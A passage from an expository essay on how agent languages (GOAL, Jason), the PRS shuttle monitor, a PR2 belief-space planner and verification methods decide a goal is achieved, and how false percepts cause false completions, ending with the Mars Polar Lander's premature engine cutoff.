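These definitions don't refer to the state of the world. GOAL treats an action as a programmer-specified function that turns one belief base into another. If the specification of sweep(room1) adds clean(room1) to the beliefs, GOAL drops the goal as soon as the robot has swept, even if the robot hasn't checked the floor. Shakey's BLOCK routine recorded a doorway as blocked in the same way. A programmer who wants the robot to check has to leave clean(room1) out of the effects of sweeping and write a separate action that looks at the floor and records the result.

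### AgentSpeak and Jason: a goal as a pattern of plans

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak in 1996, and Jason is an interpreter, written in Java, for an extended version of it. AgentSpeak has no goal base. An achievement goal, written !g, calls for a plan that brings g about, and a test goal, written ?g, checks whether g is among the agent's beliefs. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. For a cleaning robot, a plan might be:

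```
+!clean(R) : battery(B) & B > 0.2 <- sweep(R).
```

When the robot acquires the goal clean(R) for some room R and its battery is more than 20% full, it sweeps R. Despite its name, this is a goal to do, because the plan does not check whether R is clean afterwards.

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, showed that programmers could get goals to be without changing the language. Their declarative-goal pattern turns the plan above into three:

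```
+!clean(R) : clean(R) <- true.
+!clean(R) : battery(B) & B > 0.2 <- sweep(R); ?clean(R).
+clean(R)  : true <- .dropGoal(clean(R), true).
```

The top line applies when the agent already believes the goal is achieved, and does nothing. The middle line sweeps and then checks the robot's beliefs, and the plan fails if the robot doesn't believe the room is clean. The bottom line runs whenever the belief clean(R) appears while the robot is still working, and ends the work at once. The argument "true" in .dropGoal means that the goal ends in success, so the plan that set the goal continues with its next step.

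By default, the agent gives up if the test at the end fails. A fourth plan, `-!clean(R) : true <- !clean(R).`, makes it try again, and further patterns add conditions for giving up, such as a low battery. None of these additions affects a goal that has ended in success, because Jason generates no failure event for it.

### One false percept

Suppose a robot is sweeping room1, which is dirty, and has to lock it afterwards. The camera misreads one picture and reports clean(room1), and the next picture corrects the error. In GOAL, a looking action updates the belief base with each report.

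| Moment | GOAL | Jason with the declarative-goal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is sweeping | goal base contains clean(room1) | cleaning plan is running, and the plan that called it will lock the room next |
| False percept arrives | clean(room1) enters the beliefs, and the interpreter deletes the goal in the same step | the new belief triggers .dropGoal, sweeping ends in success, and the calling plan moves on to locking |
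| Percept is corrected | clean(room1) leaves the beliefs, and the goal base stays as it is | the lost belief creates an event, but no plan has it as a trigger, so the interpreter ignores it |
| Afterwards | no rule that requires the goal clean(room1) can fire | robot locks a dirty room |

The goal does not return in either language. Both agents now have a correct belief base, with no entry for clean(room1), but without the goal neither has any reason to clean the room. The error can spread further in Jason, because the calling plan treats the step as finished and continues with steps that rely on it.

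In Jason, an agent can stop cleaning even after a corrected picture has removed the false belief that the room is clean. The interpreter handles events one at a time, and the condition of the bottom plan is "true". If the event +clean(room1) is still waiting when the correction arrives, it will therefore still end the cleaning. Replacing "true" with clean(R) would prevent this.

The harm from a brief misreading depends on how often the program tests whether the room is clean. The one-line plan never tests clean(room1), so the robot would have swept to the end. If the programmer had added only the closing test ?clean(R), the misreading would have mattered only if it was in the belief base when the sweeping ended. The full pattern responds to every new belief, so the robot can stop when someone else has cleaned the room, but one bad picture can also stop it.

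A programmer can bring the goal back with a rule that creates it from beliefs. In GOAL, a rule could adopt clean(room1) whenever the agent neither believes it nor has it as a goal. In Hübner and colleagues' example, a museum robot adopts the goal of cleaning a spot when it perceives waste there, and the goal ends in success when the robot no longer believes there is waste. If the camera briefly loses sight of the waste, the robot abandons the job, but it starts a new one when it perceives the waste again. Sardina and Padgham have a similar rule in their language, by which an idle agent that believes the room is dirty should consider adopting the goal of cleaning it. In all of these cases, the robot recovers because the programmer wrote down why the goal existed. If the goal came from a single instruction, such as a person asking once for room1 to be cleaned, there is no such percept to recreate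 it.

In GOAL, a conjunctive goal can survive a false percept without an extra rule. Suppose the agent's goal is the single formula "clean(room1) and clean(room2)", and room2 is still dirty. If the agent falsely perceives that room1 is clean, it drops clean(room1) as a goal but keeps the whole formula, which doesn't yet follow from its beliefs. After the correction, clean(room1) still follows from the goal base but no longer follows from the beliefs, so by the definition of a mental state it is a goal again. (The update rule above only removes goals, so an implementation has to recompute such consequences.) The agent doesn't have this protection if it has a separate goal for each room, or if room1 is the last room to be cleaned.

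### Maintenance goals

An achievement goal ends once the agent believes it has been achieved. A maintenance goal is a condition that the agent has to keep true, so the interpreter has to respond each time the agent stops believing the condition holds. *A Common Semantic Basis for BDI Languages*, by Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, compares several BDI languages and lists both types, along with "perform" goals, which end once the agent has chosen a plan for them, and queries to the belief base.

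In Jason, Hübner and colleagues' maintenance pattern needs only two lines on top of the plans for achieving the goal:

```
clean(room1).
-clean(room1) : true <- !clean(room1).
```

The top line makes the agent assume at the start that the room is clean. The other line creates an achievement goal whenever that belief disappears. If the cleaning robot had used this pattern, the corrected picture would have removed the belief clean(room1), and the robot would have adopted the goal again.

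The pattern reacts to the loss of a belief, so it still fails when a misreading persists. If a dirty camera lens makes every floor look clean, the robot keeps believing the floor is clean and never sweeps. Conversely, a single picture that wrongly shows dirt makes the robot clean a clean room. Hübner and colleagues' museum robot partly addresses such errors for its battery. It removes the belief battery_charged when the charge falls below 20% and restores it only at 100%, so small errors in the reading around either threshold don't make the robot shuttle between the charger and its work.

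A maintenance goal also never finishes, which is wrong for many tasks. Someone who asks for one parcel to be delivered doesn't want the robot to bring it back each time the recipient moves it. An intermediate design would keep an achieved goal inactive for a while before dropping it. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) defines what it means to suspend, resume, abort or drop a goal. With those operations, a programmer could suspend clean(room1) when the robot first believes the room is clean, and drop the goal only after a later look confirms it.

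### For and against testing beliefs

The main argument for testing beliefs is that an agent has nothing else to test. De Boer and colleagues write that the beliefs "represent all the information that is available to an agent" for deciding whether to drop a goal. A programmer could not write a rule that deletes the goal only when the room is really clean. Any better evidence, such as a second camera or a person's report, would also enter the belief base, so the agent would still be testing its beliefs.

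The rule also separates running a plan from succeeding at it. Hübner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to be at some location and executes a command to go there. In a changing environment, the command may finish with the robot elsewhere, and the test at the end of the plan detects this if the robot's belief about its position is right. Sardina and Padgham's language restarts a plan that has ended with the goal's condition still unmet, and ends the goal if the condition becomes true while the plan is running.

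An agent that believes it has achieved a goal could stop acting but keep the goal on record for later checks. If the interpreter deletes the goal instead, a false completion becomes permanent, because there is no longer a goal to check.

Beliefs in these languages also have no degrees of confidence. A formula based on one blurred picture counts the same as one based on fifty clear ones, and the belief base need not record which is which. A programmer can work around this by adding clean(room1) only after several pictures agree, but that safeguard is in the code that turns pictures into beliefs, which the language leaves entirely to the programmer. When a robot's goals specify a level of confidence, the safeguard is part of the goal.

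GOAL's definitions also do not distinguish an action that cleans the room from one that only inserts the belief that it is clean. Inserting a formula into the belief base is one of de Boer and colleagues' two examples of what an agent can do. A program that inserted clean(room1) without sweeping would still delete the goal, and only the programmer can prevent this.

### Disagreeing sensors on the space shuttle

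SRI's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI system, is an example of careful work on beliefs. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied it to faults in the shuttle's Reaction Control System, the small jets that control the vehicle's attitude. Helium pushes fuel and oxidizer to the jets, and regulators reduce the helium's pressure from about 3,000 pounds per square inch to about 245 before it reaches the propellant tanks.

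Two copies of PRS ran side by side. One, called RCS, contained the malfunction procedures from the shuttle's manuals and used only pressures and valve positions. The other, called INTERFACE, read the sensors and worked out the pressures. RCS never handled raw sensor readings, so its procedures stayed short and all the cross-checking was in INTERFACE.

In one test scenario, a pressure sensor on an oxidizer tank jams at 170 psi, while a second sensor on the same tank reads the normal 245. The low reading sets off an alarm, and RCS requests the pressure from INTERFACE. INTERFACE has meanwhile detected the mismatch between the sensors. It waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is brief, and if one reading is then outside normal limits, it assumes that sensor is faulty. Astronauts and mission controllers used the same procedure. INTERFACE then reports 245 psi, and RCS concludes that the alarm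 was false.

If INTERFACE had answered the request before examining the sensors, it would have averaged their readings and reported 207 psi, a pressure neither sensor had measured. Georgeff and Ingrand prevented this by marking certain procedures as safety handlers and adding a higher-level procedure that runs all of them before anything else. INTERFACE therefore doesn't form a belief that depends on a suspect sensor until the check is complete.

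PRS allows for delay in the same way when it checks valves. When an astronaut moves a switch, the valve takes about two seconds to follow, and until then the position indicator disagrees with the switch. INTERFACE starts a check, suspends it until the two agree or ten seconds have passed, and warns the crew only if they still disagree. It reports a valve closed only when the indicator shows it closed.

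The rule for choosing between sensors assumes, however, that an abnormal reading is more likely to come from a broken sensor than from an abnormal tank. If the tank had dropped to 170 psi and the other sensor had jammed at 245, the rule would reject the correct reading and dismiss a real alarm. Georgeff and Ingrand mention procedures that compare upstream and downstream sensors, which could settle such a case, but PRS used them when a sensor had no partner.

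PRS also skipped any goal that its database listed as achieved. The procedure for an overpressurized tank required closing two valves, and PRS did nothing about one of them because it believed that valve was already closed. INTERFACE's constant checks made such a belief more trustworthy than most. Still, Georgeff and Ingrand tested the system only on a simulator they had built, with faults they had chosen, such as incorrect sensor readings, stuck valves and leaks. They wrote that several critical research problems had to be solved before PRS would be reliable enough for real space operations.

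### What verification proves

Because BDI programs state their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, researchers can prove properties of them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues use program model checking, in which a tool runs through every possible execution of the agent's code. A complete model of the agent's surroundings would be too complicated, so they analyse the program to find which percepts it can receive and have the tool try every combination.

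This changes what they prove. In temporal logic, □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". B means "the agent believes".

| | Property of the world | Property they check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □ ¬bad | □ B ¬bad |
| Success | ◇ good | ◇ B good |

For the cleaning robot, the property in the bottom right corner is ◇ B clean(room1), which means that the robot will eventually believe the room is clean. The run with the misread picture satisfies this property, and the model checker would count it as a success because it cannot represent the difference between a true percept and a false one.

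Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "any guarantees here are about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They accept it partly because, as Smith also points out, a proof about the real world depends on a model of it, and even the model's builders might overlook some of its assumptions. Also, in many of their applications, engineers already trust the control system and want to know whether the decision-making program would choose as a human operator would, given the same information. The agent's beliefs are the right starting point for answering that question.

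Their method also lets a user add assumptions about the world as separate logical statements, so the step from belief to fact takes one line. If ◇ B clean(room1) and □ (B clean(room1) → clean(room1)) hold, then ◇ clean(room1) follows. The second formula is the added assumption. It says that the robot never believes room1 is clean when it is dirty, which rules out false completions by stipulation. The proof shows exactly where the guarantee depends on perception, but it doesn't establish that the perception is good enough.

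Later work in the same tradition still writes the agent's belief into the formula. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a BDI agent for settings such as a nuclear waste store, where a rover takes radiation readings at a series of waypoints. The paper's sample property for verification is that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". The design keeps raw sensor data alongside the beliefs derived from it, so that the rover can explain itself. If the rover turns back because of an obstacle, it could show the image to the operator, who could judge whether there was an obstacle. A person could check a claim to have arrived in the same way, but only after the rover had made it.

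Other researchers have begun to include perception errors in the proof. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divides a task into scenarios, each with its own environmental conditions, and uses a dataset for each one to measure how often the neural network errs. These error rates replace the network in a probabilistic model, which the method uses to bound the system's chance of error as conditions change. The case studies are a simulated small racing car and an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

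Such a bound depends on the measured rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model fitted directly to perception data may be too favourable, in which case the verifier can approve an unsafe system. In an invented example, a network calls 5 out of 500 pictures of dirty rooms clean. The measured error rate is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. Over 100 independent checks of a dirty room, the higher rate would raise the chance of a false completion from 63% to about 90%.

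## A PR2 robot whose goals are levels of confidence

Goals in belief-desire-intention languages don't specify how sure the agent must be before it stops. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, roboticists at MIT, put the required confidence into the goal. They worked with a PR2, a wheeled research robot built by Willow Garage, with arms, grippers and stereo cameras on a movable head. Its goal would be "with probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard" rather than "the cup is in the cupboard". They described an early version in 2011 and gave the fullest account in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (2013).

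### Belief states and conditions on them

A belief state here is a probability distribution over the ways the world might be. If an object is in one of three locations, the belief state consists of three probabilities, such as (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). After every action, a program called the state estimator updates these probabilities from the sensor results, using the sensors' error rates and the failure rates of the robot's movements.

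For the PR2, the belief state is a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) over the positions and orientations of the robot's base and every known object. The joint distribution also records how errors in these estimates are correlated. For example, the positions of two cups seen in one image may be very uncertain relative to the room, even though the distance between the cups is estimated precisely.

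Each predicate in a goal is a test on the belief state that returns true or false. For the object with three possible locations, BLoc(l, ε) is true if the probability that the object is at l is at least 1 − ε. BVLoc(ε) is true if at least one location has a probability of at least 1 − ε. The planner needs BVLoc because a search should identify the object's location, but nobody can know in advance which location that will be.

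For a continuous quantity X, such as a cup's position along a shelf, the condition is

B(X, v, ε, δ): Pr(|X − v| < δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here v is the target value, δ is the tolerance and ε is the acceptable chance that the actual value is outside the tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 5 cm, the condition requires a probability of at least 95% that the cup is within 5 cm of v. A companion paper, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Unifying Perception, Estimation and Action for Mobile Manipulation via Belief Space Planning*, gives a version for positions relative to another object, since a robot reaching for a cup needs to know where the cup is relative to itself.

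The goal from the opening example is BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05). To test it, the software computes the cup's "shadow", a volume meant to contain the whole cup with 95% probability, and checks whether the shadow lies inside the cupboard. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out that they approximate the shadow with polygons, so the actual probability may be lower.

In the notation used earlier, the labelling function f now returns a distribution, and the goal test G is a condition on that distribution. The robot can always evaluate G exactly, because G depends only on probabilities the robot itself computes. Whether it is right to stop then depends on whether the things to which it assigns a probability of 95% are true 95% of the time.

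### Planning backwards to another look

The planner works backward from the goal. It determines what the belief state would have to be just before the last action, then before the action preceding that, and so on until it reaches a condition that the current belief state satisfies. This requires a description of how each action changes beliefs.

In the paper's example with three locations, the goal is BLoc(0, 0.05), so the robot must be 95% sure that the object is at location 0. When the robot looks at a location, it detects the object 80% of the time if the object is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. A detection therefore multiplies the odds that the object is there by 8. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so one detection achieves the goal only if the odds beforehand are at least 19/8, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.70.

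Moving the object fails one time in five. If the robot is certain that the object is at location 1 and moves it to location 0, it is then only 80% sure that the object is at location 0. The planner therefore never relies on a move alone to reach 95% confidence and adds a look after it. That look is enough only if the robot is at least 70% sure after the move. To be that sure, it must be at least 88% sure of the object's starting location, which usually takes another look before the move.

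The main practical difference from the languages in the last section is that the planner includes looking whenever the robot can't reach the required confidence without it. Looking is an action like any other, with preconditions, an effect and a cost. In GOAL, the programmer had to add the inspection by hand.

The planner assumes that each look will detect the object. It gives each look a penalty of 1 − log p, where p is the probability of a detection, so looking where the object probably isn't carries a high penalty. If the result differs from the one planned, the estimator updates the belief state, and the robot replans if the old plan no longer applies.

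The table follows the paper's example run. The actions and results are Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's, and the probabilities follow from their error rates.

| Action | Result | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Look at 0 | not detected | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Look at 2 | not detected | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Look at 0 | not detected | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
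| Look at 1 | detected | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Move from 1 to 0 | | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Look at 0 | detected | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The robot first looked at location 0, although the object was more likely to be at location 2, because finding it at location 0 would have saved a move. After the move, the robot's confidence was 0.75, too low to satisfy the goal, which became true only after the final look.

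The paper's printed search tree gives the probability required before the last look as about 0.67, but the paper's own formula gives 0.70. From 0.67, a detection would raise the probability only to 0.94. An error like this leads to at most one extra look, because the goal test uses the estimator's belief, not the planner's prediction. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez intended this division, writing that the planner's model can be fairly crude but the estimator has to be as accurate as possible.

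Planning for positions works the same way. Suppose the robot must know a cup's position to within 5 cm with a probability of 95%. If the distribution is Gaussian, its standard deviation can be at most 2.55 cm. If the last action is a look with a camera whose error has a standard deviation of 4 cm, the requirement before that action loosens to 3.31 cm. If the last action is a movement that adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the requirement tightens to 1.58 cm. (These are the paper's numbers, with its unit read as 10 cm.) Because each look loosens the earlier requirement, plans with noisy cameras often end with several looks in a row.

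### Tests in simulation and on the robot

In *Pre-image backchaining in belief space for mobile manipulation* (2011), Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez simulated a PR2 that had to become confident that it was holding an object, starting from a very uncertain position estimate. It could gather information by looking or by attempting a grasp, which brought the touch sensors in its fingers into contact with the object. With attempted grasps alone, it needed 6.80 actions on average. They calculated from their formulas that looks alone would have taken about 73 actions, because each look was so imprecise. When the planner could combine the two, the average fell to 4.93. They called these results preliminary.

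The companion paper simulated a PR2 that had to move a small blue cup to another part of a table. A large red object that was not in the robot's initial model hid the cup. The planner treated unobserved space as possibly occupied, so the robot scanned the room before moving through it, found the red object, added it to the model and moved it out of the way. A planner that made the closed-world assumption would have treated the unobserved space as empty.

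On the real PR2, the goal was a 95% probability that a soda box was in a region on the left side of a table. A soup can blocked the robot's grasp. The robot planned four looks at the can and needed only two. It then drove closer, which made its position estimates less certain, and looked again. The soda box was too far from where the plan had assumed it to be, so the robot discarded that part of the plan and made a new one.

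After moving the can out of the way, the robot didn't check the can's exact position, because nothing in the plan depended on it. The robot did look at the soda box after putting it down. The box's estimated position was already satisfactory, but the robot had driven a short distance while carrying it, and the remaining uncertainty was too large for the goal condition. A run took about seven minutes on average, about half of which was planning.

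In another test, the robot had to put the soda box and the soup can alternately into the same part of a cupboard, moving whichever one was in the way. It typically completed several cycles before failing in one of two ways. Sometimes the soda box slipped in the gripper and then hit the table or the cupboard. At other times the path planner, which makes random choices, produced a very long route, and the robot accumulated so much uncertainty along it that it collided with something.

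The slipping box shows that the robot's belief state left out uncertainty about its grip. The predicate BHolding(o, g, ε) is supposed to mean that the robot is holding object o in grip g with probability 1 − ε. But its test only compares a single recorded grip with g and doesn't use ε, because the implementation kept no estimate of how uncertain the grip was. The planner treated the recorded grip as certain, so it had no reason to schedule a look at the box in the robot's hand. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proposed modelling this uncertainty so that the planner would schedule one.

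The reported tests also include no count of how often the robot stopped when the object was outside the target region. They show that the robot looked when it needed information, but not whether its 95% confidence was accurate.

### What a threshold guarantees

A robot's beliefs are calibrated if their probabilities match frequencies. For example, the goal should hold on 80% of the occasions when the robot assigns it a probability of 0.8. If the estimator's error rates are right, the robot's beliefs are calibrated and a useful guarantee follows. The derivation and numbers below are an illustration and do not come from Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's papers.

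Suppose a robot can only look and is 50% sure that the cup is on the shelf. Its camera reports a detection 80% of the time if the cup is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a detection is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and a detection raises the belief to 0.89. The chance of no detection is 0.55, and a missing detection lowers the belief to 0.18. The average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.45 × 0.89 + 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.5, the same as the initial belief.

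For any camera with known error rates, a look can raise or lower the robot's belief, but the expected change is zero. If the robot could expect a look to raise its belief, its belief should already have been higher.

Now let the robot stop when its belief first reaches a threshold d, and let q be the chance that this ever happens, starting from a belief b. In the runs that stop, the belief ends at d or more. In the others it is at least 0. Since the average has to stay at b, q × d can't be greater than b, so

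q ≤ b/d

With b = 0.5 and d = 0.95, the robot stops in at most 53% of runs, however many times it looks. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality. Because the robot's belief is calibrated and is at least 0.95 when it stops, the goal is false in at most 5% of the runs where it stops.

Together these figures mean that at most 0.53 × 0.05, or about 2.6%, of all runs end in a false completion. The cup is missing from the shelf in half of the runs, so the robot wrongly stops in at most about 5.3% of those, even with unlimited looks. By contrast, a yes-or-no test that errs in 1% of checks gave a 63% chance of a false completion over 100 checks. The yes-or-no test discards every negative result, while the robot's belief falls with each one, so an isolated false detection usually isn't enough to raise the belief to the threshold.

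The 53% limit doesn't apply to a robot that can also move the cup, because moving the cup onto the shelf can make the goal true. The robot's belief should then rise too, as it did in the table when the move raised the probability of location 0 from 0.01 to 0.75. The 5% limit on false stops still applies, provided that the estimator correctly models every action, including any effect on the sensors.

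### When the sensor model is wrong

All of this depends on the estimator's error rates, and especially on how it treats repeated looks. In another invented example, a detector is right 80% of the time whether or not the cup is on the shelf. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the cup is there, and the detector reports the cup in each of three pictures. If the errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 4, so the belief rises to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.985. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot stops after the third picture.

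Suppose instead that the pictures share one error, perhaps because a reflection on the shelf looks like a cup every time from where the robot is standing. The second and third pictures then add no information, and the probability that the cup is there is still 0.8. An estimator that treats the pictures as independent will still compute 0.985, and one stop in five will be a false completion instead of one in 65. Even if the pictures share an error in only half of the cases and are independent in the rest, three detections justify a belief of only 0.86.

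The 2011 version of the planner comes close to this example. It measured how accurately the robot knew an object's position by counting detections since the base last moved, and it required three before a grasp. Restarting the count after each movement made sense because driving made the robot less certain of where it was relative to the object. But it also meant that all three detections came from the same base position, where they were most likely to share an error.

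The Gaussian version has a similar weakness. Each look shrinks the standard deviation by an amount that depends only on the assumed camera noise, not on what the camera records. With noise of 4 cm, three looks bring the standard deviation down to 2.3 cm, which is enough for a tolerance of 5 cm. If the camera is also miscalibrated by 6 cm, the estimate will be about 6 cm off after three looks and after a hundred, but the robot will be more confident in it after a hundred because the computed standard deviation will have fallen to 0.4 cm.

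Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge in a footnote that observation noise in real robots "is seldom actually independent", but consider the assumption of independence accurate enough for planning. That is reasonable for the planner, because a bad plan leads to replanning. However, the goal test depends on the output of a Kalman filter, which in its standard form also assumes independent noise, and no later step corrects an overconfident belief that passes the test.

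Other assumptions in the 2013 system can cause the same problem. The estimator assumes that every detected object is identified correctly, so mistaking one cup for another never lowers its confidence. It doesn't treat a failure to detect an object as evidence that the object has gone. It also discards a detection as an outlier if the detected position is very unlikely under the current belief. This filters out many detector errors, but if a visitor moves a cup whose position the robot has estimated precisely, the robot may reject the first correct detection of the cup in its new place. Shakey also had trouble when visitors moved objects, and a narrow Gaussian can make the old position harder to correct.

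An engineer can represent a shared error as another unknown quantity in the belief state. Further pictures from the same spot would then eventually stop raising the belief. In the reflection example, the belief would stay at 0.8, and a planner working towards 0.95 would have to choose a different viewpoint or another sensor, such as touch. The planning method can already do this if the estimator's model includes the shared error, but someone has to think of the error or measure it.

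### Goals about objects the robot has yet to find

In these systems, the goal named particular objects. Kaelbling, LaGrassa and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Specifying and achieving goals in open uncertain robot-manipulation domains*, let the goal describe an object that the robot may not have encountered. For a heavy object on a certain table, the goal was

∃o. B(Den(λx.Heavy(x), o), 0.9) ∧ B(In(o, table1), 0.9)

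In words, the goal is for there to be some object o that the robot is at least 90% sure is heavy and at least 90% sure is on table 1. B(φ, p) means that the robot assigns φ a probability of at least p, and Den means that the description fits the object.

The goal puts "there is an object" outside the belief, so the robot has to be 90% sure that one particular object is a heavy green can. This gives it a reason to examine the objects. If the phrase were inside the belief, the robot could meet the goal without identifying a can. Suppose 22 objects are on a desk and each has an independent 10% chance of being a heavy green can. The chance that at least one of them is would be just over 90%, although the robot couldn't point to any of them with confidence.

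A real PR2 robot faced two oil bottles, one nearly full and one nearly empty. In one run it looked at a bottle, picked it up, estimated its weight from a very noisy force sensor in its wrist and concluded that it was probably not heavy. It then picked up the other bottle, found it heavy enough and put it on the right table. In repeat runs with the bottles in different places, the robot succeeded with various sequences of looks and lifts. In a test with a green can, a green soda box and a red box, it reliably moved the green soda box despite errors in the detected positions and types.

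Each of the two beliefs in the goal can be wrong 10% of the time, so the chance that both are right could be as low as 80%. The software multiplies the probabilities within a description as though they were independent. In the paper's main example, the goal is a heavy green can, and the object the robot finally chooses has a 0.91 probability of being a can. Its probabilities of being green and heavy must therefore multiply to about 0.99 for the whole description to reach 0.9. The example defines "heavy" as 400 grams or more, but a belief of 0.9 that a bottle weighs over 400 grams doesn't show that the person who asked would call it heavy.

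### Beliefs from learned perception

More recent systems often compute these probabilities with neural networks. *Online Grounding of Symbolic Planning Domains in Unknown Environments* (Lamanna, Serafini and colleagues, 2021) describes OGAMUS, an agent that explores simulated rooms, records objects as it finds them and uses trained classifiers for predicates such as on(apple, table). It counts a predicate as true when the classifier's probability for that predicate exceeds a threshold, and it returns success as soon as its list of facts satisfies the goal. The planner has no actions for raising a doubtful probability, so OGAMUS doesn't look again to confirm a goal.

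After a successful action, the robot also records the effects the action is supposed to have. If these conflict with what it perceives, it keeps the expected effects. The planner's own model can therefore produce a false on(apple, table), just as Shakey's could produce a false record of a blocked doorway.

The classifier for "on" had a precision and recall of about 98% on a test set of 8,678 pairs of objects. When the task was to put one kind of object on top of another, OGAMUS succeeded in only 50% of 400 episodes. The success rate was 80% when the simulator supplied the true objects. With the agent's own detector, only 28% of the objects in its records matched real ones. The failures include collisions and objects that the agent never found, so the success rates don't measure how often it stopped too early. Still, a classifier tested on correctly identified objects can look much better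 than the goal test that uses it.

*Seeing is Believing* (2025) combines planned information gathering with learned perception. It uses vision-language models to estimate the belief state of mobile robots that see only part of their surroundings. Its predicates over beliefs have three values, so a planner can distinguish false facts from unknown ones and plan actions to find out what the robot doesn't know. The robots completed more of their long tasks, and did so more efficiently, than with baseline methods that didn't handle uncertainty explicitly or didn't plan information gathering efficiently.

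A three-valued predicate lets the planner decide when to look, but it doesn't supply the probability that the threshold guarantee requires. If the robot stops when the model answers "true", the chance of a false completion depends on how often that answer is wrong in that kind of scene. Asking the same model about three similar pictures doesn't provide three independent checks, because the same error can recur, as it can in three pictures of a reflection.

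## Spacecraft that wrongly concluded they had landed

If a robot leaves a cupboard too early, a person can send it back, but a lander that switches off its engines too early falls to the ground. Software probably shut down the engines of Mars Polar Lander too early in 1999. Software also misjudged the height of Schiaparelli over Mars in 2016 and of Hakuto-R Mission 1 over the Moon in 2023. Investigators worked out step by step what each program had computed, and in the two later cases they had data sent during the descent. The published tests of Shakey and the PR2 give no such account of a false completion.

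These landers did not plan but followed a fixed sequence, starting each step when the software found that a condition had been met. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes Mars Polar Lander's last five and a half minutes as a series of operations, "each triggered by an external event, a calculation, or an elapsed time". The crashes are therefore no evidence about planning, but a touchdown test works like a goal test because the first positive result ends the descent. A planner that used the same test would have cut the engines at the same moment.

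### Mars Polar Lander: a flag set at 1,500 metres

On 3 December 1999 Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and nobody heard from it again. To save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, therefore had to base its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) on the code, the design documents and tests on similar hardware.

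Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so contact on any one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and set a flag for that leg when two readings in a row showed contact. When the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the software checked the sensors and marked as failed any that already signalled contact. From then on, it stopped the engines if a flag was set for any leg whose sensor had not been marked as failed.

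The software began reading the sensors long before the lander reached 40 metres, because the designers wanted to keep the processor load constant. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make the sensors signal contact for a few milliseconds. The software never reset a contact flag once it was set.

| Time after entry | Height and speed | What happened, according to the board's reconstruction | Sensor reading | Flag |
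|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 13 s | about 1,500 m, on the parachute | legs finish unfolding | brief contact | raised |
| up to 5 min 16 s | falling to 40 m | lander leaves the parachute and brakes with its engines | no contact | raised |
| 5 min 16 s | 40 m, 13 m/s | radar enables the touchdown test, and the sensor passes its check | no contact | raised |
| just afterwards | just below 40 m | software cuts the engines | no contact | raised |
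| about 2 s later | ground, about 22 m/s | lander crashes | | |

The check at 40 metres made things worse. The sensor passed because it showed no contact at that point, so the software accepted its earlier report of contact.

Requiring two consecutive readings gave little protection, because both could fall within the same jolt. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always raises the flag, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Two tests of a sister lander's legs at Martian temperatures produced signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. Either set of signals would have caused an early shutdown, since a false signal from one leg was enough.

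Requiring more consecutive readings would have been an awkward fix. In the earlier tests, the average signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and a 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings. The software would therefore have needed five in a row, and the fifth could come as late as 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, which was all the time allowed. Clearing the flag at the start of every cycle adds no delay, and the engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, added a line of code that does this.

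The fault best fits the "out of date" type, although the stored record of touchdown had never been true. At 1,500 metres the sensor responded to a real movement of the leg, so its signal was a poor indicator of touchdown. At 40 metres the sensor's reading was correct, but the software used the stored one.

### Why the tests missed it, and how sure the board was

Engineers knew about the false signal from a leg test on 16 June 1997, but the programmers who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later did not, and the engineer responsible for the sensor did not attend the review. The system requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until shortly before landing, but did not mention that the reason was false signals. Nobody copied this requirement into the software requirements, so nobody tested whether the software met it.

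In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running. This could have exposed the error, but the sensors were wired wrongly, so the software received no signal from them. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Another test simulated a sensor stuck in the contact position. The software correctly ignored that sensor, which gave the engineers some confidence in the code.

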